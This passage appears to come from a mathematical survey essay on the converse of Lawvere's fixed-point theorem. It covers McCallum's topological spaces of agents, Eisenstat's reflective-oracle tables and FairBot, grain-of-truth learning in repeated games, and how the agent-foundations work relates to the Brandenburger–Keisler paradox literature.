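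McCallum also offers a substitute that keeps his two topologies. In the topology for acting agents, two strings are close only if they agree on a countable, possibly infinite, initial stretch. In the topology for observed agents, they are close if they agree at finitely many chosen places. A continuous policy then depends on only countably many bits of the observed agent, so a countable string can encode it. Each agent's string begins with the code for its policy, so every continuous policy belongs to some agent. The map from agents to policies is continuous because all agents with the same initial stretch have the same policy.

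Deriving Brouwer's theorem from this also requires the diagonal h(y, y) to be continuous in y as an observed agent, because Lawvere's proof applies α to the diagonal and then needs an agent whose policy is the result. Higuchi points out that the surjection alone does not guarantee this continuity. McCallum's spaces can never have it, because their observed agents form a compact space. If the diagonal were continuous, the argument about infinite sequences of bits would again produce a continuous policy that belongs to no agent. McCallum checks a different condition, whether an agent's policy takes a value in a given range for at least one observed agent, and this does not control what happens when the agent observes itself.

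Other spaces allow a substitute of this kind. We can describe each agent by a pair (a, b) of numbers from 0 to 1, where a is the probability that it takes A on observing itself and b is a serial number. There are enough serial numbers to give every continuous policy q its own. For that b, Brouwer's theorem gives an a with q(a, b) = a, and we assign q to the agent (a, b). The remaining agents take A with probability a whatever they observe. Every continuous policy then has an agent, and the diagonal is a, which is continuous. Lawvere's proof works for this table, but we can't use it to prove Brouwer's theorem, because we already used that theorem to construct the table. Agents with neighbouring serial numbers also have unrelated policies, which is what Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

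McCallum conceded that his space might be too big for practical use. In *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, the forum post that announced the preprint, he suggested that much shorter strings might suffice for policies computable in polynomial time. Mennen replied that restricting the computing time would not shorten the strings below the limit for computable orderings in general. Attaching to each number a record of how long its comparisons take turns any slow computable ordering of the numbers into a fast one, because the longer input allows more time.

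By late 2026, neither a journal version of the preprint nor any other solution for topological spaces seems to have appeared. Higuchi's survey describes the scope of McCallum's result but does not reproduce the proofs. Given the gap in one dimension, Garrabrant's question is best regarded as open.

### A universe in which the table exists

Outside topology, the answer can be yes. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) construct a topos in which there is a surjection from the natural numbers onto the functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. In this topos, Brouwer's theorem for cubes of every finite dimension follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. There is no such surjection if the circle replaces [0, 1], as Garrabrant's test requires.

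The construction starts from a sequence of numbers in [0, 1] found by the logician Joseph Miller. Many different strings of bits encode this sequence. In a numbered list of the programs that read an encoding and output a number, if the n-th program outputs the same number for every encoding of the sequence, then that number is the sequence's n-th term.

A program can compute a number missing from the sequence by steering away from each term in turn, but which number it computes can depend on how the sequence is encoded. To steer away from a term, the program must decide, for example, whether the term is below 0.6 or above 0.4. For a term near ½ both are true, and the encoding can affect which one the program finds first. In the topos, a number exists only if a program can compute the same number from every encoding, so Miller's sequence lists all of [0, 1].

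However, the logic of this topos is only intuitionistic, and the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once, fails in it. The topos also does not provide a new proof of the ordinary Brouwer theorem, because Miller's proof that his sequence exists already uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Miller assigns each program the interval of numbers it might output across all encodings of the sequence, and looks for a sequence whose n-th term lies in the n-th interval. The intervals depend on the sequence, so he needs a fixed point, which the generalised theorem gives him. Bauer and Hanson remark that readers may find this use of a fixed-point theorem either ironic or fascinating.

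## Reflective oracles as an answer to the converse problem

In November 2017, eight months after Garrabrant asked for a space of agents that contains every continuous policy, Eisenstat found a complete table for a different class of functions, those that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. Eisenstat thought this answered the question in spirit, but noted that the topological version was still open.

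### Answers that may be random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles to model players who can read each other's source code. If two programs play Matching Pennies and each simulates the other before choosing, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it doesn't answer questions about programs that consult it.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can query the same oracle. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle may answer at random, and if so it does so afresh each time. Two conditions define it:

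- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always 0.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The oracle then returns 1 for p = 0.6 and 0 for p = 0.8. For p = 0.7 neither condition applies, so the oracle can return either answer or choose at random. If M may run forever, the conditions can leave the answer open for a whole range of p. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must return 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, but the conditions don't determine its answer in between.

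These conditions took several attempts to formulate. According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, Fallenstein began with truth predicates in logic, and Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead. An early version required the oracle to return 0 for any program that did not halt with every oracle, which made it harder to define a reflective form of Solomonoff induction.

A contrarian program queries the oracle about itself with p = ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

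1. If r is below ½, the program outputs 1 with probability above ½. The first condition then requires r to be 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If r is above ½, the program outputs 0 with probability above ½. The second condition then requires r to be 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If r is ½, the program outputs each digit with probability ½ and neither condition applies.

So the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 half the time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way. The probability is ½ because the program asks about the threshold ½. A contrarian that asks about the threshold p = 0.7 must get the answer 1 with probability 0.3, and so outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

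Repeated queries do not help the contrarian. Suppose it queries the oracle 1,001 times on whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the majority answer. The only consistent r is still ½, so the majority answer is as unpredictable as a single answer.

### A complete table

In Eisenstat's table, the entry in row i and column n should be the probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. But some programs may never halt, and the probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to less than 1. The universal Turing machine's table has undefined entries for the same reason. Eisenstat's totalizing lemma solves this problem by giving a mechanical way to convert any program into one that halts with probability 1, always outputs 0 or 1, and outputs each with at least the same probability as the original.

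The converted program never runs the original. It carries out a binary search for the original's probability of outputting 1, and stops at a random point in the search. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Query the oracle about the original program, with the midpoint of the interval as the threshold.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
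3. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0, and start again.

For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise outputs 0, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Threshold | Answer | Interval kept | Has output 1 | Has output 0 | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
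| 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

After each round, the probability that the search has output 1 equals the lower end of the interval, and the probability that it has output 0 equals 1 minus the upper end. The interval shrinks towards 0.7, so these probabilities approach 0.7 and 0.3. The search takes two rounds on average, because each round ends it with probability ½.

If the original program might run forever, the search assigns the missing probability to the outputs 0 and 1. For example, suppose the original outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below 0.3, so the upper end of the interval never falls below 0.3. It answers 0 for every threshold above 0.5, so the lower end never rises above 0.5. The converted program therefore outputs 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5,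 and the oracle's answers determine the exact value.

Eisenstat's first theorem now follows. Call a function g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] oracle-computable if some program always outputs 0 or 1 and outputs 1 on input n with probability g(n). The converted version of this program outputs 1 with probability at least g(n) and 0 with probability at least 1 − g(n). These lower bounds add up to 1, so each probability must equal its bound, and g is a row of the table. The table is also oracle-computable, because one program can take i and n and run the search.

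Lawvere's theorem now applies, so every operation on [0, 1] that programs can carry out with the oracle must have a fixed point. The contrarian policy 1 − f(y, y) has a row, and the diagonal entry of that row is ½. The operation that sends every v below ½ to 1 and every other v to 0 has no fixed point. To carry it out, a program would need a definite answer to whether v is below ½, even when v is exactly ½. The oracle does not have to give a definite answer in that case, and it cannot give one for the contrarian policy.

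Eisenstat thought the result would look more like Garrabrant's original question if it were set in a cartesian closed category whose arrows were the oracle-computable functions. He suggested building such a category with methods from topos theory, but left that for later work.

### Brouwer's theorem, in a circle

Garrabrant had hoped to use a complete table to prove Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. Eisenstat gave such a proof for continuous functions h from a cube of any finite dimension m to itself.

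1. Put enough information about h into an ordinary oracle. For each box with rational corners and each rational interval, the oracle records whether a given coordinate of h stays within that interval throughout the box. A program can then compute h to any accuracy.
2. Build a reflective oracle that also has access to this information.
3. Let each number i stand for a list of m programs, and let the entry in row i and column n be the list of their m probabilities on input n. Each entry is then a point in the cube.
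4. Apply h to the diagonal. The result is oracle-computable, because programs can use the reflective oracle to compare the probabilities on the diagonal with any fraction. It is therefore a row, and the entry where this row crosses the diagonal is a fixed point of h.

The proof is valid but circular, as Eisenstat acknowledged, because the second step needs Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a guess about how likely the oracle is to answer 1 to each query and how likely each program is to output 1. This guess restricts the next one. When a query asks whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, the oracle must next answer 1 if the guessed probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Each program's next probability comes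 from following it for one step, averaging over the outcomes if that step is a coin flip or a query. A guess that is an acceptable successor to itself gives a reflective oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a guess exists.

Kakutani's theorem suits this problem because it allows each guess to have a set of acceptable successors. For the contrarian, the oracle's probability of answering 1 must jump from 0 to 1 as the program's probability of outputting 1 passes ½. If only 0 and 1 were acceptable at ½, no guess would be consistent.

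The theorem also requires that any mixture of two acceptable successors be acceptable. Probabilities can be averaged in this way, but there is no comparable way to average points on a circle, so Eisenstat's construction passes Garrabrant's circle test.

### An agent that returns what it gets

A month before Eisenstat's post, Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asked for a space X with a ubiquitous function from X to the policies on X. He calls a continuous function f from X to Y ubiquitous if, for every continuous function g from X to Y, some point x has f(x) = g(x). Ubiquity is a stronger condition than having a complete table. A ubiquitous function reaches every point of Y, because g could be constant, and it must also agree somewhere with every non-constant g.

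Garrabrant's motivation came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can read each other's source code. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Both players therefore do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. He wanted a "FairBot" that cooperates with every opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it.

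A complete table doesn't obviously contain an agent that treats each opponent as that opponent treats it. For any agent A, the table contains an agent A′ that treats each opponent as that opponent treats A. But if Carol cooperates with A with probability 0.9 and with A′ with probability 0.1, then A′ cooperates with Carol with probability 0.9, which matches how she treats A rather than how she treats A′.

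If f is ubiquitous, then FairBot exists. Let g send each agent B to the policy "treat every opponent as that opponent treats B". Ubiquity guarantees that some agent B has g(B) as its own policy, and this agent is FairBot.

The same method gives an "UnfairBot", which cooperates with probability 1 − v when its opponent cooperates with it with probability v. If FairBot and UnfairBot meet, their probabilities of cooperating must be equal and sum to 1, so each cooperates with probability ½. Garrabrant notes that having both agents would lead to a contradiction in modal combat, an earlier framework in which agents choose definite actions according to what they can prove about each other. He adds that reflective oracles already provide a true FairBot and may offer everything he wanted from a ubiquitous function, except the simplicity of not having to deal with computability.

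Eisenstat's third theorem shows that his table is ubiquitous among oracle-computable functions. Let e be an oracle-computable rule that assigns a policy to each program. A mechanical procedure then turns any program i into a program s(i) that carries out the policy e(i). By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program i behaves exactly like s(i), so its row in the table is e(i).

For FairBot, this gives a program that obtains its own code and runs the randomised search on whether its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, its probability of cooperating only has to equal itself, so any number from 0 to 1 is consistent. FairBot's definition therefore doesn't determine whether two FairBots cooperate, and the outcome depends on the oracle.

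### What the answer gives up

An agent with a reflective oracle can compute, to any precision, the probability that it will take a given action, but it cannot always determine which action it will take. In Eisenstat's table, no agent can escape this limit by being cleverer, because any program that could turn the oracle's random answers into a reliable prediction of its own action could also do the opposite of what it predicted.

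This also limits what the oracle can be used for. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. Their proof uses a particular reflective oracle that a program can approximate ever more closely, but without being able to determine when the approximation is close. A program with a halting test could determine this. It could then calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about the program itself, instead of making the query, and output whichever digit was less likely. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which is impossible.

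The oracle also isn't computable. The original existence proof doesn't construct one and relies on the axiom of choice, so at first it was unclear how far beyond ordinary computation such oracles were. Leike and colleagues found the approximable one with a trial-and-error search. Stage k covers only the first k queries and assigns each a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs the programs for k steps to check whether these answers already break one of the two conditions. If they don't, it extends them to the next stage, and if no extension works, it returns to an earlier stage and revises the answers there. The search can always continue because a reflective oracle exists, and it eventually stops revising any given stage because each stage has only finitely many possibilities.

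At stage 10 there are already 1,025¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, candidates. Wyeth nevertheless considers the existence of such a procedure one of the main attractions of reflective AIXI, because it can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. He regards the model's unlimited computing power as its one serious limitation, and Demski and Garrabrant make the same criticism. The oracle therefore solves Emmy's problem with self-reference but not her problem with size.

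The third drawback is that reflective oracles are not unique. For example, a program can query the oracle about itself with p = ½ and output the answer unchanged. Different reflective oracles make this program output 1 with probability 0, ½ or 1, and the two conditions give no basis for choosing among them.

Fallenstein and colleagues show that when agents interact, an agent with two possible actions can choose the better one with a single query to the oracle. The agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with a probability above ½ if action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and below ½ if action 0 does. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random.

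Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each keeps to their own left (0) or their own right (1). Each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If the second driver chooses right with probability s, the program in the first driver's query outputs 1 with probability s. The first driver therefore chooses right if s is above ½ and left if it is below. Three outcomes are consistent, and they are the Nash equilibria of the game: both drivers choose right, both choose left, or both choose each side with probability ½.

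Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Conversely, they turn a finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. The contrarian's single query becomes a game with three players. The first player's choice represents the answer, the second has to imitate the first, and the third enforces this imitation by playing a variant of Matching Pennies against the second.

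They present the result as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. But the result doesn't settle which equilibrium the players will reach, because that depends on the choice of oracle. The drivers avoid a crash in the first two outcomes because they happen to share an oracle. If they used different reflective oracles, neither oracle's guarantee would cover a program that consults the other.

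### Players who have to learn

In these games each player knows the others' programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know only the payoffs and learn about each other by playing the same game repeatedly. They showed that such players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the others' actual strategies. This condition is hard to meet for a broad class of strategies, because the best response to uncertainty about the whole class must itself belong to the class, and a player who can predict a class of strategies is usually more powerful than anything in it.

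Leike and colleagues give an example with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is also in the class. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. The class of all strategies computable with a given reflective oracle is far larger and still has the property.

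The 2016 convergence result is for players who use Thompson sampling. They repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore, whereas an ordinary Bayesian player in an unknown game may never try an action that seems dangerous, and so never discover that it is safe.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues return to Kalai and Lehrer's setting. They say that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They prove that in a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole reflective class eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In repeated Matching Pennies, if the players care little about future rounds,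 each ends up showing heads about half the time, although nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise.

The paper also extends the approximable oracle from programs with two outputs to programs with any finite number. This needs a stricter definition, which requires the oracle to have a single cutoff for each output, given a program and input. The oracle answers 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. In a forum post announcing the work, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* (2025), Wyeth says that the paper mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper had left implicit.

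These results don't conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar had shown that a class of strategies cannot meet four conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and define a contrarian strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find what program t would probably do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program t, and in round t the contrarian is certain to do something else. This diagonal argument shows that the class fails Nachbar's condition, so his theorem doesn't rule it out.

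Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that all players share an oracle critical but hard to justify for people. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. They leave open which probability distributions, beyond those computable without an oracle, programs can compute no matter which reflective oracle they use. An answer would show how much of the theory depends on the choice of oracle.

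*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study from Google, is mainly about self-prediction. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat each choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of such an agent can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where the standard game-theoretic choice is to defect. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the worlds the agents consider include ones containing such agents.

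### A predictor that its own hypotheses can copy

The most recent paper, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), returns to prediction without players. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the class of hypotheses contains an optimal predictor, meaning that no hypothesis in the class ever does better by more than a fixed factor. But a program can only approximate this predictor's forecasts, and it can't tell when the approximation is close. Giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle doesn't solve this, because computing the forecasts of the optimal predictor for the larger class then takes a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the class contains an optimal predictor whose forecasts programs can compute using that same oracle.

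Kusum shows that this predictor can learn rules that cover only part of its input. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if someone uses its predictions to choose the unrestricted bits, although a normalised version succeeds. The reflective predictor's probability for the correct repeated bit approaches 1 no matter how the other bits are chosen.

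The proof relies on the fact that programs with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies those forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis is therefore in the class too, so the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis. The hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the repeated bits, so the predictor must do well there. The length of the rule's description limits the total error. If that length plus a fixed constant is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is below 3,500.

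The same method works for rules that give probabilities, such as "every second bit is 1 with probability 0.8". Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised version of ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn such rules, and the question is still open.

Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts contain the whole class. Each probability that any hypothesis in the class assigns is stored in the predictor's forecast after a particular history, which consists of some number of 1s followed by a 0. A probability p is stored as ⅓ + p/3, so 0.6 becomes about 0.533. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the predictor loses at most a factor of 3 in accuracy. Since the predictor belongs to the class, it also stores its own forecasts. If the forecast after one of these histories stored itself, its value v would satisfy v = ⅓ + v/3, so v would be ½. It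 isn't known whether every optimal predictor in the class contains the class in this way.

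## Whether the theorem connected game theorists and safety researchers

Safety researchers used reflective oracles to derive Nash equilibria and to work on a problem that Kalai and Lehrer had posed in 1993. This work involved a lot of game theory, but Lawvere's theorem may have had nothing to do with the connection between the two fields, since a researcher can study games for years without hearing of the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox and people can use the theorem without any interest in games.

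A citation between the two lines of work would be the most obvious sign that the theorem connected them. Shared authors, acknowledgements or conferences would be weaker evidence, since people can publish in the same volume without reading each other. The best evidence would be a result that someone learned from one group and used in the other's work.

### Who cites whom

Abramsky and Zvesper could not have cited Garrabrant's question, because their paper circulated in 2010 and appeared in a journal in 2015, two years before he asked it. The 2010 version cites 25 works, mostly on category theory, domain theory and epistemic game theory, and acknowledges two funding bodies but no individuals. Any citation linking their paper to the safety work therefore had to come from the safety researchers or from someone writing later.

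The 2015 paper on reflective oracles would have been a natural place to make this connection, but Fallenstein and colleagues cite neither Lawvere nor Brandenburger and Keisler there. They do cite game theorists, most relevantly Ken Binmore, who had run into the same obstacle in 1987. Binmore imagined players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before the game. He wrote that a universal machine could then predict the others' behaviour, but could not do so perfectly while also taking part in the game. He concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the passage and show that players with a reflective oracle can reason perfectly about each other after all, provided that the oracle sometimes answers at random.

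They also compare their oracles with an idea from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action "self-ratifies" if it is still the best choice once the agent considers the evidence that choosing it provides. Suppose two players in Matching Pennies can predict each other, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player chooses heads, that is evidence that the second has foreseen it and will show tails, so the first player would rather have chosen tails. Choosing tails fails to self-ratify for the same reason, but flipping the coin does self-ratify.

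Fallenstein and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem for self-reference, citing it from a textbook. Ten years later, Meulemans and colleagues use the same theorem to introduce the program that contradicts its oracle. Kleene's theorem is an instance of Lawvere's theorem and is sufficient for both uses.

By 2025 safety researchers were writing directly for game theorists. Wyeth and colleagues reprint a small dictionary that translates between the two fields' terms, in which an agent is a player and a stochastic policy is a mixed strategy. Their 25 references include Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar, and an impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young on predicting rational opponents. They do not cite Lawvere, Brandenburger and Keisler, or Abramsky and Zvesper. They remark that "diagonal arguments" would normally stop a program from predicting its own behaviour, but name no general theorem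 behind those arguments.

Missing citations do not prove ignorance, and in the 2017 posts they are especially weak evidence of it. Garrabrant's post has no reference list. He thanks eleven people, most of them by first name only, for conversations that led to it. Any of them might have known the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox and seen no use for it in a problem about continuous functions.

McCallum wrote a conventional paper that credits MIRI with the question. Its three references are to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, Lawvere, and Stephen Simpson's book on the logical strength of theorems. He was writing for mathematicians and submitted his first attempt to the journal *Geometry & Topology*.

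Work on the paradox continued separately. Karimi's paper cites Lawvere as well as Abramsky and Zvesper, but it first circulated in January 2016, before Garrabrant posed his question. In 2026 Yamada restated Abramsky and Zvesper's version for several players in a study of statements that nobody can know. Others now reach Lawvere's work independently of both groups. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, a paper on machines that simulate themselves, has a short reference list that includes Kleene, Lawvere and Yanofsky.

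Higuchi's survey of Lawvere's theorem appears to be the only work that cites both Abramsky and Zvesper and anything that grew out of Garrabrant's question. The first edition, from March 2025, cites McCallum for the connection he draws to Brouwer's theorem but does not mention Abramsky and Zvesper. The second edition, from October 2026, also covers Abramsky and Zvesper, two chapters away from McCallum.

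Higuchi's survey presents Abramsky and Zvesper's paper as a relational form of the theorem. Higuchi warns that calling the paradox a "two-person Russell paradox" is no substitute for stating the conditions on the players' beliefs. Higuchi discusses McCallum's result under topology, and similarly warns that it is not an unconditional application of Lawvere's theorem, but does not mention there the agents that prompted McCallum's question. Neither passage refers to the other. A table comparing seven settings for the theorem has no row for players' beliefs or for topological spaces of agents.

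### How Lawvere reached the safety posts

Garrabrant learned of Lawvere's theorem through Qiaochu Yuan, who had asked the same question around 2014. Garrabrant does not mention epistemic game theory in his account of where the problem came from.

The two groups do share a source besides Lawvere. In *Self-Reference and Fixed Points* (1984), Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela extended Lawvere's theorem and studied its converse, asking whether a structure in which every allowed function has a fixed point must come from a larger structure that represents its own functions. Abramsky and Zvesper cite the paper when noting that the proof of Lawvere's theorem works under a weaker assumption than his. A commenter on Garrabrant's post cited it for the converse, which Soto-Andrade and Varela had proved for certain ordered sets.

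The commenter added that the 1984 paper had listed the case of [0, 1] as an unsolved problem. If so, something close to Garrabrant's question had been in print for 33 years, in a paper that logicians working on players' beliefs already knew. The commenter planned to adapt the paper's construction to the interval, but doubted that it would carry over directly, because continuity means something different for ordered sets.

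Another commenter recommended domain theory and credited that idea to Yuan as well. The 2010 paper cites a long handbook chapter on domain theory that Abramsky co-wrote, and two of the paper's complete belief models come from that field. Both groups were looking for self-representing structures in the same branch of mathematics.

### Shared editors and shared mathematics

A short version of the reflective-oracle paper appeared in the proceedings of Logic, Rationality, and Interaction, a workshop held in Taipei in October 2015. One of the three editors was Wesley Holliday, who has also written with Eric Pacuit about the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox. This seems to be the closest the two groups have come to meeting. Somebody who knew the paradox had access to the safety researchers' work, but the resulting reflective-oracle paper doesn't mention the paradox.

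Garrabrant came close to Abramsky's mathematics once more. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe an agent's situation with a table. The rows are the agent's possible acts, the columns the possible states of its environment, and the entries the outcomes. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the entries record how much she likes each outcome.

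| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mathematicians call such tables Chu spaces. A map from one table to another sends acts forwards and environments backwards, and Garrabrant and colleagues use these maps to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. They cite the category theorist Michael Barr and an online guide from Stanford. Abramsky published a paper on Chu spaces and physical systems in 2010, and he and Zvesper cited it in the 2012 version of their paper. Abramsky and Zvesper also cite Barr, but not the same work that Garrabrant and colleagues cite.

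Ann's beliefs about Bob already have this form. Her states are the rows, his states are the columns, and each entry is 1 if she considers his state possible and 0 otherwise. Each belief relation in Abramsky and Zvesper's paper is therefore a Cartesian frame with two outcomes.

The methods don't carry over as easily as the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues usually treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, since two acts with identical outcomes give the agent no real choice. In the earlier model with two states for each player, Ann considers only Bob's state u possible in both of her states, so her table has two identical rows. Merging them hides the paradox, because the diagonal predicate D contains her state 2 but not her state 1. Her two states differ only in Bob's table, where they are the columns.

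A Cartesian frame also separates the agent from its environment by design, and "Cartesian" refers to that separation. The tables in Garrabrant's 2017 question have a diagonal because they have agents along both sides.

### The two uses side by side

| | Abramsky and Zvesper | Garrabrant | Eisenstat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | one player's states | agents | programs with a reflective oracle |
| **V** | true and false | probabilities | probabilities |
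| **Map without fixed points** | negation | none that is continuous | none that the programs can compute |
| **Direction** | from negation to a missing belief | from a hoped-for complete table to Brouwer's theorem | from a complete table to fixed points |
| **Assumption relaxed** | relations replace functions, and a row need match a predicate at only one place | only continuous policies need rows | the oracle may answer at random |

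The table shows how Abramsky and Zvesper applied the theorem to the paradox itself. Garrabrant started from the point where the inference from negation to a missing belief fails, and Eisenstat constructed a complete table by changing which functions count.

Both groups also loosened the requirement of an exact matching. Abramsky and Zvesper build models in which each of Ann's types matches exactly one set that she can assume, but they remark that completeness needs only a function from her types onto those sets and a function that picks a type for each set. Brandenburger and Keisler had asked only for the first function, and in their setting the second always exists. Garrabrant first asked for an exact matching between agents and policies, then settled for a surjection.

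But the intermediate option is impossible for agents, because Eisenstat's argument rules out any continuous way to pick an agent for each policy, so a safety researcher who borrowed the logicians' weaker condition would have been looking for something that can't exist.

### Results that could have crossed over

The closest match is a condition that both groups used under different names. If we replace predicates with continuous functions, a table satisfies Abramsky and Zvesper's "very weak point-surjectivity" exactly when its diagonal is "ubiquitous" in Garrabrant's sense, meaning that every continuous function agrees with the diagonal at some point.

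Garrabrant wanted more than that. He asked for a ubiquitous function from agents to whole policies, and much of his original problem goes beyond what Lawvere's proof needs. Suppose the agents are the numbers from 0 to 1, and agent x takes action A with probability x whatever it observes. The diagonal then sends x to x, and by Brouwer's theorem every continuous policy agrees with it at some x. This table therefore passes the weaker test, even though its only policies are constant.

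Abramsky and Zvesper's lemma on belief chains, by which completeness passes back from Bob to Ann, could also have saved effort for any safety researcher who tried to make Garrabrant's problem easier by separating the agents who choose (principals) from those who act (delegates). In this version, each principal appoints a delegate, and each delegate observes one principal and then takes action A with some probability. No delegate has to observe a delegate, so there seems to be no diagonal.

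Suppose that every continuous policy towards principals belongs to some delegate, that every delegate has a principal who appoints it, and that appointments and actions vary continuously. If we give each principal the policy of its delegate, then every continuous policy towards principals belongs to some principal, so the principals alone solve the original problem. Splitting the agents into two kinds therefore gains nothing, and the negative results that Simmons and Armstrong proved apply to the space of principals.

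The lemma changes slightly if principals may choose at random. Suppose a principal flips a coin between two delegates, one of whom takes action A with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The principal's policy is then to take A with probability 0.5, although neither delegate has that policy. When Ann is unsure what Bob assumes, her row in the composite table also combines the possibilities, but as a union of sets rather than an average.

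Game theorists could, in return, have borrowed Eisenstat's table as a belief model in which considering a state possible is a matter of degree. Both players' states are numbered programs. In state y, Bob considers Ann's state x possible to the degree that program y outputs 1 on input x. In every state, Ann is certain that Bob's state has the same number as hers.

Then for every graded predicate that programs can compute with the oracle, Bob has a state in which he assumes it, and Ann has a state in which she is certain that he assumes it. One such predicate is a graded version of D. Its value at Ann's state x is 1 minus the degree to which Bob considers x possible when he is in the state that Ann, in x, considers possible. In the state where Ann is certain that Bob assumes this predicate, he considers her actual state possible to degree ½, so there is no contradiction.

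An economist might reasonably find this unsatisfying. Bob's degrees are not probabilities for Ann's states, since they need not add up to 1. Ann is never uncertain about which state Bob is in, so her beliefs about him are far from complete. If a predicate is half true of her state, she also can no longer tell from it whether Bob has ruled that state out. The model still shows that the safety researchers' solution applies to the paradox, and that it again requires giving up a definite answer about oneself.

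Abramsky and Zvesper's method of constructing complete models would have been harder to transfer. It builds types in layers and requires that we can always forget the most recent layer of detail. If Ann considers certain of Bob's detailed types possible, we can blur them into coarser types and obtain a coarser belief. But we can't blur a policy in a similar way. A policy may be to help one agent and refuse another with the same coarse description, and then it gives no single way to treat agents that fit that description.

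Domain theorists can avoid this problem, but the domains they use to do so, such as the one in Higuchi's complete table, don't obviously help with [0, 1].

### A missed exchange, or no need for one

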